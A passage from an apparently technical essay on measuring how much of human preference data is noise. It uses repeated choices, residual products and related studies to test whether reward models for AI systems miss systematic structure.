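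Ger and colleagues then analyzed data from 54 people who had done the task in three sessions. A standard theory predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores less well. The network predicted choices better than the theory did, by about the same margin at all IQ levels. The researchers provisionally concluded that the theory predicted participants with lower scores less well because their choices were noisier, not because it described them worse.

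That conclusion assumes that the network learned everyone's strategy equally well. If people with lower scores used strategies that were harder to learn from a few hundred choices, the network would also have failed to improve on the theory. The sessions took place months apart, so changes in how people chose over that time could have had the same effect. A modest difference is also hard to rule out with only 54 people.

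Ger and colleagues offer a second measure, the number of training passes through a person's data before the network's predictions on other data start to get worse. Noisy data contain less to learn, so training should stop earlier. In the simulations, this number correlated with the true amount of noise at between −0.62 and −0.74. It averaged 227 for people with lower IQ scores and 333 for those with higher scores. But it also depends on the network's settings and the amount of data, so it can only rank people within one study and can't provide a noise ceiling in bits or percentage points.

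### Is the plateau human noise?

Training a large network for every experiment is expensive. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) propose using small language models as ready-made estimators of noise ceilings. They fine-tuned 14 models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Their main comparisons use eight of these, which could all take in equally long transcripts.

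| Average loss, in nats (lower is better) | Eight fine-tuned models | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.509–0.537 | 0.647 |
| New experiments | 0.788–1.033 | 0.869 |

In familiar experiments, increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters reduced the loss by only 0.019 nats, and the loss of a reproduction of Centaur fell within the same range. The models appear to have reached a ceiling set by human noise.

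Other results in the paper make this less certain. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. When Oh and Gobet made that set four times as large, the loss of the 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 0.528 to 0.513, most of the way to the largest model's 0.509. The smaller model's earlier loss therefore reflected a limit on training as well as human noise.

Four successive doublings of the training data also reduced the largest model's loss, by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Oh and Gobet reasonably conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little. But if the gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, further doublings would reduce the loss by about 0.03 nats in total, slightly more than the difference in loss between the best and worst of the eight models. Four gains are limited evidence for this extrapolation, but they don't suggest that the models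 have reached the ceiling exactly.

Oh and Gobet ask whether the plateau comes from the data or the method, since training a model to predict the next choice may not extract all the structure in Psych-101. They suggest adjusting all the parameters in the smallest models to test whether the plateau arises because so few were adjusted. They also point out that all their models are variants of one architecture. The models also had the same training data and objective, so their agreement is weak evidence that no structure remains to be found.

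Exact repeats would provide better evidence. If self-agreement in one of the familiar experiments implied an average entropy of at least 0.50 nats, a model with a loss of 0.51 would be almost at the ceiling. If the entropy could be as low as 0.40 nats, we still wouldn't know whether the model was close to the ceiling.

Losses are higher on new experiments, which may be because those experiments are noisier or offer more options. But the noise is the same for all eight models, so when one scores 0.788 and another 1.033, the second must be missing at least 0.24 nats of structure. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet therefore trust their ceilings only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. A developer should be just as cautious about applying a learned ceiling from one kind of prompt to another.

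### Models that receive a person's earlier choices

A learned ceiling is a fair standard for a reward model only if the network used to estimate it receives the same inputs as the reward model. In the earlier case of two equal groups with opposite tastes, a reward model that receives only the two replies can predict at most 50% of choices correctly. A network that also receives one earlier choice by the same person, on a comparison that divides people in the same way, can reach 82%. With three such choices it can reach 88%, close to the 90% it could reach if it were given the person's group.

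The gap of up to 38 points shows that a personalised model could predict much more, but the reward model may still be right about the replies.

Katahira (2025), in *Excessive Flexibility?*, argues that recurrent networks can adapt to individual differences as they process a person's sequence of choices. Removing names and demographic details from the inputs therefore doesn't make a network's predictions the same for everyone.

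Centaur, which also has this advantage, exceeded the estimated noise ceiling in both experiments for which Binz and colleagues calculated one, including one on choices between gambles. They explain that Centaur can use patterns across a session that standard ceilings don't account for. When they had it predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched existing cognitive models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling. Centaur could exceed the ceiling because the ceiling was for a model with less information.

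The same problem affects Centaur's main result. Its average loss on new participants was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. But each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could infer each person's habits from the transcript. Some of its advantage probably came from recognising individual differences rather than from a better account of how people do the tasks.

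Kuperwajs and colleagues avoided this by giving their network only the current board, the same input their cognitive model received. For reward models, developers could train one flexible network on the prompt and the two replies, and a second that also receives the person's earlier choices. If the reward model predicts choices less well than the first network, the gap reflects structure that the reward model is missing. The improvement from the first network to the second is a rough estimate of how much personalising could help.

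### Shortcuts and the dispute over Centaur

Some critics suspect that models like Centaur ignore the task and rely on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice. Oh and Gobet cite two studies of four experiments each, in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the past choices. Oh and Gobet ran a larger test on 27 experiments, removing parts of the transcript and measuring how much of the models' improvement over random guessing remained.

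| What the model received | Improvement over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Vague placeholders for what people saw and the feedback they got | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

The last two versions kept a minimal description of the available options. Replacing details such as "a small white triangle" with "a shape" made the models worse than guessing, so the models relied on what participants had seen and been told. Removing the instructions made their predictions only slightly worse, as in the earlier research.

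However, the test doesn't show how much past choices alone can predict. Measuring that would require training a separate model on them. Such a model shouldn't do worse than guessing, because with enough data it could at least learn to guess. Oh and Gobet's models did worse because they had learned from full transcripts and made overconfident predictions when most of the content was missing.

Oh and Gobet argue that a learned ceiling is informative only if the model uses the information in the experiment, which seems too strict. If a tendency to repeat the last choice helps predict new people's choices, it is a real regularity, and the model's score is a valid lower bound on the ceiling for any model with the same inputs. The model's reliance on repetition matters when researchers compare its score with that of a reward model that doesn't receive past choices, or apply the score to a new task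 where the tendency may not hold.

Centaur doesn't need to explain the mind, or predict choices in the way that people make them, to provide a noise ceiling. A model used for that purpose should be flexible enough to fit almost anything. Many objections to Centaur concern whether it explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that it contains no mechanisms of cognition and could learn to fit behavior that no human would produce, such as memories that grow stronger with time. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to a reader completing a story about someone else's experiment. Both objections may be right, but neither prevents Centaur from being used to estimate the ceiling.

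*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with no special training on the two-step task could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur when given a description of the task. This undermines the idea that Centaur's success reveals something special about human thinking. But it may support using Centaur as a ceiling, because similar scores from models with different training make it slightly more likely that they are close to the ceiling.

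The more serious problem with treating a flexible model's score as the ceiling is that a specialised model sometimes outperforms it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, and a cognitive model designed for the task predicted people's choices better. The ceiling on that task must therefore be higher than Centaur's score.

The same paper found that Centaur predicted choices well in tasks it had trained on but did poorly at producing humanlike behavior when it made the choices itself. In one task, the better option changed without warning, and in some runs Centaur never switched. Its predictions may have looked better because the transcript included the person's most recent choices. Once someone has switched, a model can predict many of their later choices by predicting that they will stay with the new option, even if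 it could not have predicted the switch.

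## Testing whether a reward model misses systematic structure

Repeat pairs can reveal structure that no existing model has found, unlike a flexible network, which can reveal only structure it has learned. One surprising choice may be due to chance, but if people repeat their surprising choices more often than a reward model's probabilities imply, the model is wrong about those comparisons.

### A wrong model at the accuracy ceiling

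Suppose that in every comparison of a test set, a reward model gives the reply it favors a 0.75 probability of being picked. In half of the comparisons, only the favored reply contains a worked example, and people pick the favored reply with probability 0.95. In the remaining half, only the other reply contains one, and people pick the favored reply with probability 0.55. The model makes the same prediction in both halves because it ignores worked examples.

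This model looks excellent by the usual measures. It predicts 75% of choices correctly, and so does a model that takes worked examples into account, because people favor the same reply in both halves. Its predictions are also calibrated, since people pick the favored reply 75% of the time. Only the log-likelihood would differ, because ignoring worked examples lowers the score by 0.17 bits per choice, from the ceiling of −0.64 to −0.81.

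The omission could do more damage outside this test set. If worked examples always affect people's choices this strongly, people will choose a reply with a worked example over an otherwise equally good reply without one about 80% of the time, while the model would predict 50%. Training an assistant on the model's scores would not reward it for including worked examples.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits a model's expected squared error into three parts. Calibration loss arises when choice rates don't match the predictions on average, grouping loss arises when a model gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities, and the rest is irreducible. In the example, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.04 and the irreducible loss is 0.1475, but the total of 0.1875 doesn't show how large each part is.

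### Multiplying the residuals

Code each choice y as 1 if the person picks the favored reply and 0 if not. The residual is the choice minus the model's prediction, y − m. To test the model, multiply the two residuals in each repeat pair and average the products. For one person and one comparison, the expected product is

E[(y₁ − m)(y₂ − m)] = E[y₁ − m] × E[y₂ − m]

= (p − m)²

The first line holds because the two choices are independent once the person and the comparison are fixed, and the second because each choice equals p on average. Averaging over the test set gives E[(p − m)²], the model's systematic squared error.

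Each residual is the systematic error, p − m, plus a random error. The systematic error is the same in both repeats, and the random errors are unrelated and average to zero, so the product of the two residuals is (p − m)² on average. Squaring a single residual would also square its random error, which adds the noise variance, p(1 − p).

In the example, a repeat pair has three possible results.

| Choices in the pair | Product | Share of pairs if p were always 0.75 | Actual share of pairs |
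|---|---|---|---|
| Favored reply both times | 0.0625 | 56.25% | 60.25% |
| Each reply once | −0.1875 | 37.5% | 29.5% |
| Other reply both times | 0.5625 | 6.25% | 10.25% |
| **Average product** | | **0** | **0.04** |

The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the model's predictions are typically off by 20 percentage points. On any set of repeat pairs, the average product equals the model's squared error minus the floor of (1 − A)/2 derived earlier. Researchers can calculate the product for each pair to see which pairs contribute most.

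Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, prove this result without assuming that the model is calibrated or that p follows any particular pattern. They contrast it with Rina Foygel Barber's 2020 theorem that, with only one response per input and no assumptions about p, any valid confidence interval for p must usually include 0 or 1. Such an interval can't show that p is close to 0.75, for example, but a second response per input removes this obstacle.

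The second response must be new. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that copying a single response to make a pair reveals only the total uncertainty, not how much of it is noise. In the example, copied answers would give an average product of 0.1875, which is the model's whole squared error. People who repeat remembered answers cause a milder version of this problem. If p were 0.75 everywhere and people copied one answer in ten, the average product would be about 0.019 even though the model was perfect.

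Researchers must also fit the model without using either choice in the pair. If a model memorised everyone's first answer and predicted it with certainty, its first residual would always be zero, so every product would be zero and the model would appear to have no systematic error. In the example, its true systematic squared error would be 0.1475, more than three times that of the model that ignores worked examples.

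The average product limits how many predictions can be badly wrong. If the average is 0.01, at most a quarter of the predictions can be off by 20 points or more, because a larger share would push the average higher. Johnson and colleagues use this reasoning to turn an average over repeat pairs into confidence intervals for individual probabilities.

However, the average product doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model predicts 0.75 for every comparison, but p is 0.85 in four fifths of them and 0.35 in the rest. Its predictions are 10 points too low in most comparisons and 40 points too high in the others, and its average product is also 0.04. A third answer to each comparison would distinguish this model from the one that ignores worked examples, because the average product of three residuals estimates the mean of (p − m)³, which is −0.012 for this model and 0 for the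 other. Detecting that difference would take several hundred comparisons with three answers each.

### Comparing observed and predicted agreement

A companion check uses self-agreement. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, people would agree with themselves at a rate of

predicted agreement = E[m² + (1 − m)²]

Write p as m + d, where d is the model's error on one comparison. Expanding p² + (1 − p)² and averaging gives

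observed agreement − predicted agreement = 2E[d²] + 2E[(2m − 1)d]

If the model is calibrated, its errors average zero among comparisons with the same prediction, so the last term disappears. This leaves 2E[(p − m)²], which is twice the average residual product. In the example, the model predicts that people's self-agreement will be 0.625, and their actual self-agreement is 0.705. The difference is 0.08, so the average residual product is half of that, 0.04.

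This check needs only the self-agreement rate and the model's predictions, so outsiders can sometimes apply it to published results. But it can give the wrong answer if the model is poorly calibrated. In the earlier example of clear, leaning and toss-up comparisons, the overconfident model predicts self-agreement of 79.5%, while people achieve 67.7%. Half of the observed rate minus the predicted rate is −0.059, but the model's systematic squared error is 0.014. For the timid model, the check gives 0.082, but the systematic squared error is 0.048. The residual product gives the correct error for both models.

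Vision researchers have used excess agreement to reject a theory of how people decide. According to the theory, someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right will give that answer 70% of the time. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, calculated how often such a person would repeat their answers to identical trials. They then had three practised observers judge the order of faint black and white spots in visual noise, over 33 blocks of 300 trials. Each block repeated 50 trials exactly. The observers were more consistent than the theory predicts, so some of the variation it attributes to random choice was a stable response to the images. The evidence from 22 inexperienced observers was weaker, and Murray and colleagues do not rule out that beginners choose this way.

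### How a noise parameter hides an omission

Many choice models include a parameter for how random people are. It multiplies the difference in scores before the logistic function turns that difference into a probability:

m = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

A low β (a high temperature, 1/β) pulls every prediction towards 50%. When a model omits a factor that affects choices, fitting β treats the missing factor's effect as randomness, which makes the average prediction right.

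In the worked-example case, the choice probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 correspond to score differences of 2.94 and 0.20. These equal 1.57 plus or minus 1.37, where 1.57 comes from everything the model includes and 1.37 from the worked example. If the model leaves out the worked example, the single score difference that best fits both probabilities is 1.10. A model that started with the correct value of 1.57 would therefore fit β as 1.10/1.57, or 0.70. Its developers might conclude that people choose quite randomly, when those people are responding to something the model leaves out.

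Economists and sociologists know this effect from regression. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) notes that in logistic models, omitted differences shrink the other coefficients towards zero even when they are unrelated to the variables in the model. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) simulates the formation of social ties and shows that dropping an unrelated predictor shrinks all the coefficients for network structure by roughly the same proportion. The relative sizes of the coefficients barely change in such cases, so they give little sign that anything is missing.

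In robotics, researchers have used a low β as a warning that the robot's model may be missing a feature. For *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), participants pushed a robot arm to correct its distance from a table, its distance from a person or the angle of a cup. The researchers then estimated β from the same recorded pushes with different sets of these features in the robot's model. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the estimate dropped immediately when someone tried to keep a mug upright and the robot's model included only distance from the table. The robot then learned less from the push, which kept it from learning the wrong preference. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot starts learning a new feature whenever β falls below a threshold.

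But β is also low for someone who really chooses at random. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) give the example of a person who avoids a restaurant whenever their ex is there. A researcher who doesn't know about the ex would find this person's choices erratic. Wang and Wilson used repeated bandit games to separate random choices from choices with a cause the researcher doesn't know about. The table shows how repeats would do the same for the reward model.

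| | People who always choose with p = 0.75 | People who respond to worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score difference | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average prediction | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Self-agreement | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Average residual product | 0 | 0.04 |

### How many repeat pairs to collect

If the model is right, the products have a standard deviation of m(1 − m), or 0.1875 when m is 0.75. For an 80% chance of detecting a systematic squared error of G at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent repeat pairs required is about

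7.85 × [m(1 − m) / G]²

The table assumes that m is 0.75 and that the errors are equally large in both directions.

| Systematic squared error | Typical error in m | Log-likelihood lost per choice | Repeat pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 points | 0.17 bits | 170 |
| 0.0225 | 15 points | 0.09 bits | 550 |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 0.04 bits | 2,800 |
| 0.0025 | 5 points | 0.01 bits | 44,000 |

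Detecting a typical error half as large takes 16 times as many pairs. A few hundred repeats can therefore be enough to reveal a serious omission, but showing that a model is accurate to within five points would take a very large study.

The formula is approximate. Missing structure makes the products slightly more variable, so 185 pairs would be safer for the first row. Since the true average can't be negative, researchers could reasonably use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer pairs. Predictions near 50% are harder to test. If every prediction were 50%, detecting an error of 0.04 would take about 310 pairs. The agreement check would need about 290 pairs to detect the omission of worked examples, because it uses less information from each pair.

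The study of ChatGPT replies written with and without stored memories had 75 repeat pairs. Even if the pairs were independent and the model's predictions were all around 0.75, a test on that many pairs could reliably detect only a systematic squared error of 0.06 or more, which is a typical error of about 25 percentage points. We could therefore have learned little about the model from a non-significant result.

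Collecting more answers to each comparison is more efficient if people don't remember their earlier answers. Four answers to one comparison form six pairs, while four answers spread over two comparisons form only two. When the model is nearly right, the six products are almost uncorrelated and provide nearly as much information as six separate pairs. But four answers to each of 30 comparisons cover a much narrower range of choices than two answers to each of 170, so the structure the model misses may not appear in the sample.

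#### Resampling people

Pairs from the same person are rarely independent. Someone with unusual tastes may depart from the model's predictions in the same way on many comparisons, so that person's products will tend to be large together. If 30 people contribute ten pairs each, and the products within a person have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 pairs are only as informative as about 160 independent ones.

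A bootstrap that resamples people accounts for this. Researchers draw 30 people at random from the 30 in the study, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs from each person drawn. They calculate the average product, repeat the draw and calculation several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. With only ten or so people, the interval will usually be too narrow. If everyone judged the same small set of comparisons, researchers should also resample comparisons or limit their conclusions to that set.

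Johnson and colleagues also consider intervals that are guaranteed to hold for any sample size if the pairs are independent. The simplest is based on Hoeffding's inequality and uses only the range of possible values. With 2,800 pairs and all predictions at 0.75, a one-sided version that allows for products between −0.25 and 1 would put the upper limit 0.029 above the estimate, compared with 0.006 for the usual approximation. Johnson and colleagues found that a newer method based on betting strategies gave much narrower guaranteed intervals than Hoeffding's.

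#### Negative estimates

An estimate of the systematic squared error can be negative even though the true value can't be. Every pair in which a person picks each reply once has a negative product, and a sample may by chance contain slightly more of these pairs than expected. If a model is perfect, about half of all samples will give a negative average. With 170 pairs and predictions of 0.75, values between −0.03 and 0.03 would be unsurprising for such a model.

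Researchers should keep negative estimates as they are when averaging over people, features or studies. Replacing them with zero would leave the positive errors in place and make a perfect model appear to miss structure. An average clearly below zero means some assumption has failed. For example, people may have tried to vary their answers, or the layouts may have pushed their two choices in opposite directions.

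### Finding the structure

If the average product is clearly positive, the first step is to recalibrate the model on separate data, for example by isotonic calibration, and repeat the test. If the average product then falls to zero, the model had ordered the comparisons correctly but given them the wrong probabilities. Recalibration would let the overconfident model pass the test, but it would not improve the model that ignores worked examples, because that model is already calibrated.

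The next step is to split the pairs by features of the prompts and replies, such as topic, length or formatting. The average product in each group shows where the errors are largest. If worked examples mattered only for coding questions, the average might be 0.04 for those questions and zero for all others.

But average products can miss the feature responsible. In the example, splitting by which reply has the worked example gives an average product of 0.04 in both groups, because the model underestimates the favored reply's chances in one group by as much as it overestimates them in the other. The average residuals do show the pattern, at +0.20 in one group and −0.20 in the other, so it is worth calculating both averages for every split.

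Researchers can compute average residuals without repeats. If they already suspected that worked examples mattered, a few dozen single choices would be enough to find the difference between +0.20 and −0.20. Repeats show that the model is missing something before anyone knows what it is, and how much it still misses after each discovery.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a method along these lines for data with one label per item. They take items that received similar predictions, divide them into regions by their features, and measure how much the average outcome varies between regions. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since outcomes may also vary within a region. They found grouping loss in widely used vision and language models, especially on data unlike the training set.

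Combining the lower bound with repeats shows how much of the error a feature explains. Suppose a researcher splits the comparisons by which reply is longer, and the longer reply has the worked example 80% of the time. The average residuals in the two groups will be +0.12 and −0.12, which account for 0.0144 of the 0.04. After the researcher adds length to the model, the average product will still be 0.0256, so almost two thirds of the error remains unexplained. Without repeats, the researcher might have concluded that length explained all of it.

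Splitting the data too finely creates false patterns. In groups of 20 choices, chance variation in the group averages adds about 0.009 to the apparent structure, nearly as much as real errors of typically 10 percentage points would add. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this bias. They also show that sorting predictions into broad bins inflates the grouping loss, because differences that the model did predict look like differences it missed. Residual products avoid the binning problem because each one uses the model's exact prediction.

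Testing many features will also turn up some patterns by chance, so researchers can search for patterns in half of the people and confirm them in the other half. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues note that their confidence intervals hold for a randomly chosen input but not necessarily for a subset picked afterwards. They suggest listing the subsets of interest in advance and calculating a separate bound for each. Researchers can find candidates for this list by ranking comparisons by their regret, as described earlier.

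#### Training a model to find its own errors

Johnson and colleagues also train models on pairs. The models predict two responses to the same input, and are given the first response when predicting the second. If the model's predicted probability is already right, the first response shouldn't change its prediction. If the prediction does change, the first response contained information the model lacked.

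In the worked-example case, a model trained this way would start at 75%. After seeing someone pick the favored reply, it should raise its prediction for a repeat to 80.3%, because that choice makes it more likely that the favored reply has the worked example. Multiplying the original probability by the increase gives the systematic squared error again, 0.75 × 0.053 ≈ 0.04. Unlike an average over a test set, this calculation gives an estimate for each input, including new ones with no repeats, but it requires the model to be calibrated at predicting pairs.

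Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. Their best model estimated its systematic squared error at 0.054, summed over the ten possible labels, and the actual figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimates error from the disagreement between them, so it misses mistakes they share. It estimated 0.014 when the actual figure was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, its estimate stayed at 0.014 while its actual error rose to 0.148.

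Some of the pair-trained models overfitted and produced negative estimates of their own error, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty during training to discourage this. A preference dataset with a few hundred repeat pairs would be far too small to train such a model, so the residual product is more practical for most developers.

### What a stable residual means

A positive average product shows that people depart from the model's predictions in a repeatable way. The right response depends on the cause, which may be a missing feature, the wrong functional form, differences between people, or a consistent bias such as favoring the reply on the left.

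#### Differences between people

To find out whether people share the pattern, researchers can multiply residuals from two different people who judged the same comparison. If everyone responds to worked examples in the same way, the average product between people will be 0.04, just as it is within people. If instead half the people pick the favored reply with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55, whatever the replies contain, the average product will still be 0.04 within people but zero between them.

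A pooled reward model can remove only the part that people share. The rest can reflect differences in how carefully people answer as well as differences in taste. If careful annotators pick the favored reply 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, a pooled prediction of 75% leaves residuals whose average product across the same person's repeated answers is 0.0225, even though everyone prefers the same reply.

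Testing between people doesn't require repeats, so developers can apply it to existing datasets with several annotators per comparison. They should first check that nobody has removed contested judgments, because removing them makes the remaining annotators agree too often and inflates the products.

The same trick works for other combinations of answers. The average product measures whatever error the two answers have in common.

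| What the two answers share | What their average product measures |
|---|---|
| Person, comparison and layout | All repeatable error |
| Comparison only | Error about the replies that people have in common |
| Person only | A person's general tendency, such as favoring the left side |
| One feature of the comparison only | Error that the feature explains |

For the third row, the tendency that the product measures depends on how y codes choices. If y is 1 when the person chooses the left-hand reply, the product detects side preferences, whereas if y is 1 when they choose the longer reply, it detects a preference for longer replies that the model doesn't capture.

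#### Side preferences

People's side preferences can be stable enough to look like real structure. In *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks*, participants made about 1,000 choices a day. They differed in which side they preferred and how strongly, but each person's pattern was very stable from day to day. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* found that 14 people had similar biases on consecutive days. These were perceptual tasks, and side preferences may be weaker when people read two replies and care about the answer. The biases were strongest when the options were hard to tell apart, so they are most likely to appear when the replies are similar and neither is clearly better.

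Swapping the layout on the repeat separates side preferences from everything else. For a given person and comparison, let s be the model's error averaged over both layouts, and let b be the amount by which placing the favored reply on the left raises its chances above that average. The error is s + b when the favored reply is on the left and s − b when it is on the right. The expected products are therefore

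same layout both times: E[s²] + E[b²]

layout swapped: E[s²] − E[b²]

Half the sum of the average products for the same and swapped layouts estimates the error unrelated to position, and half their difference estimates the effect of position. If people picked the favored reply with probability 0.95 when it was on the left and 0.55 when it was on the right, the average product would be 0.04 with the same layout and −0.04 with the layout swapped. If worked examples caused the error instead, the average product would be 0.04 with either layout.

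This calculation works even if half of the people prefer the left and half prefer the right, because b is squared and so opposite preferences don't cancel. In that case, position has no effect on average, and a pooled model that receives the order of the replies would learn nothing from it. A sensible design is to swap the layout for a random half of the repeats.

#### A missing feature or the wrong form

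If the pattern appears between people and persists when the layout changes, the model is missing something about the prompts or replies. It may lack a necessary input or be unable to use the inputs it has. Liang separates these two problems.

Repeat pairs alone can't show whether the reward model's inputs contained the structure it missed, because they measure error relative to everything that stays fixed about the person and the comparison. To test this, researchers can train a flexible model on the same inputs and calculate its average product on the same pairs. If the product falls from 0.04 to 0.01, most of the missing structure was available in the inputs. If it stays at 0.04, the inputs may lack the necessary information, but the flexible model may also have had too little data to learn the pattern.

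A reward model that reads the full text of both replies can already see features such as a worked example. If it doesn't account for the effect of a worked example on people's choices, it has failed to learn how much people value one, perhaps because few training comparisons isolated that feature. The inputs it lacks are more likely to be facts outside the text, such as what the user plans to do with the answer. A model that sees only hand-built features, such as length and number of headings, could easily have no input showing whether a reply contains a worked example.

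The assumption that only the difference in scores matters can also be wrong, as Peterson and colleagues found for gambles. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reverse about a quarter of their choices between gambles with similar average payoffs. When one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect, two studies found that people reversed only 2% and 5% of their choices, even if the difference in value was small. A model that uses only that difference will be too uncertain about the second kind of choice.

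#### Changes over time

Researchers should also compare the average product for repeats within a session with the average for repeats in different sessions. If the average is 0.04 at every interval, the structure is probably a lasting feature of people's choices. If it falls as the interval grows, people may be forgetting their earlier answers or changing their minds, as discussed under memory and drift. In that case, the average at long intervals better indicates what a model could predict in future sessions.

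### Diagnosing the result

The table assumes that researchers have recalibrated the model and that the repeated comparisons are a random sample of the test set.

| Result | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|
| Average product near zero, with the top of its interval below 0.01 | Predictions are typically off by less than 10 points on comparisons like these. A better model given only the person and the comparison would gain little. |
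| Average product near zero, with a wide interval | The test can't distinguish a good model from one with serious omissions. Collect more pairs. |
| Positive before recalibration and near zero after it | The model's probabilities were wrong, but it was not missing a feature. |
| Observed agreement above predicted agreement, but average product near zero | The model is still poorly calibrated on these pairs. The excess agreement is not evidence of missing structure. |
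| Positive within people and near zero between them | People differ in taste, care or side preference. A personalised model could improve, but a pooled one could not. |
| Positive both within and between people, whatever the layout | The model misses something about the prompts or replies that people respond to in similar ways. |
| The same, and a flexible model with the same inputs has a much lower average product | The inputs contain the missing structure. Change the model's form or its training. |
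| The same, but a flexible model does no better | The model may need new inputs, or the flexible model may need more data. |
| Positive with the same layout and much lower or negative with the layout swapped | Side preferences cause some or all of the pattern. Developers may not want the model to learn them. |
| Positive within sessions and much lower between them | Memory or short-lived preferences contribute. Use the result from longer intervals. |
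| Clearly negative with the same layout | The two choices were not independent, or there is an error in the data. Don't use these pairs to estimate a ceiling. |

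## Experiments that used repeated choices to split noise from structure

Psychologists have used repeated choices to find out how much of the variation that their models leave unexplained is random. Wang and Wilson did this by repeating a slot-machine game without telling the players.

### Slot machines and secret repeats

Participants played short games with two slot machines whose average payoffs differed by 4, 8, 12 or 20 points. Each payoff was between 1 and 100 points. Wang and Wilson dictated the first four plays of each game, so they knew what each person had seen. Participants then chose freely, either once or six times, and the analysis used only the first free choice.

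Several minutes later, participants played the same game again, with the same dictated plays and the same payoffs. In a session of about 23 minutes, the average participant played 154 games, including about 65 repeated pairs. Wang and Wilson analyzed data from 65 of the 80 participants. They excluded the other 15 for not being clearly better than chance at finding the better machine, but including them didn't change the main results.

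People sometimes picked the machine that had paid less so far. A model that compares only average payoffs treats these choices as noise, but some may have been consistent responses to another detail, such as one unusually high payoff.

If a person picks the lower-paying machine at random with probability p, their choices in the two games will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If the payoffs they saw completely determine the choice, their choices will never differ. Wang and Wilson estimated p separately for each difference in average payoff and for whether people had seen the machines equally often, then averaged 2p(1 − p) over the games. Pooling all the games first would have overestimated how often random choices differ. For example, if p is 10% in half of the games and 40% in the rest, choices should differ 33% of the time, but using the overall p of 25% would give 37.5%.

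Participants contradicted themselves less often than the random prediction, but their rate was still well above zero. This was true whether they had one free choice or six, and whether or not they had seen the machines equally often. Simulated players who chose purely at random matched the random prediction, so the method didn't create the difference.

### Fourteen percent and 86%

To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which the person picks the right-hand machine if this sum is positive:

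difference in average payoff + bonus for the less familiar machine + side preference + repeatable noise + random noise

The repeatable noise has the same value both times a game appears, while the random noise takes a new value each time. The model assumes both follow logistic distributions centered on zero. In the fitted model, the repeatable part accounted for 14% of the noise variance (95% interval 5% to 29%) and the random part for the other 86%.

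Wang and Wilson describe the 14% as a lower bound on the repeatable part and the 86% as an upper bound on the random part. The repeatable part includes only responses to what the person saw in that game. Where they looked, whether they were fidgeting and what had happened in the previous game could also have affected the choice, but these would usually differ between the two occasions, so their effects count as random. A researcher who recorded them might predict some of the 86%.

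However, given the interval, the data don't establish a share of at least 14%. The lower bound would also fail if people recognised a game and copied their earlier choice. When the machines seem equally good, a repeatable share of 14% implies self-agreement of about 55%, and copying 9% of answers would produce the same level of agreement. But people seem unlikely to recognise a game in a rapid series of 150 similar ones.

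Wang and Wilson also simulated players with known amounts of each kind of noise and checked whether the fit recovered them. It recovered the random noise almost exactly but underestimated the standard deviation of the repeatable noise by about 32%. Correcting both estimates would raise the repeatable share from 14% to roughly 27%. They also tried removing the bonus for the less familiar machine from the model. This raised the estimate of repeatable noise and left the estimate of random noise unchanged, as should happen when a model lacks a feature that affects choices.

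A share of noise variance can sound less important than it is. Suppose a model rates two options equally, so its accuracy is 50%. If both kinds of noise follow a normal distribution and s is the repeatable share, then

self-agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(s)/π

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

| Repeatable share of the noise | Self-agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (low end of the interval) | 52% | 57% |
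| 14% (estimate) | 55% | 62% |
| 27% (after correction) | 59% | 67% |

Even if the repeatable share is only 14%, a model that learned it could therefore correctly predict about 62% of the choices to which the current model gives 50/50 odds.

Both kinds of noise increased when participants had six choices left instead of one. The standard deviation of the random noise rose by about 7.1 points and that of the repeatable noise by about 2.6, which were similar proportional increases. People with more choices left have more to gain from exploring, and Wang and Wilson suggest that they respond less strongly to the payoffs they have seen. In the model, halving the weight on payoffs has the same effect on choices as doubling everything else, including both kinds of noise. Similarly, a low β in a reward model can mean that people choose more randomly or that they care less about the features in the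 model.

### Errors that only look random

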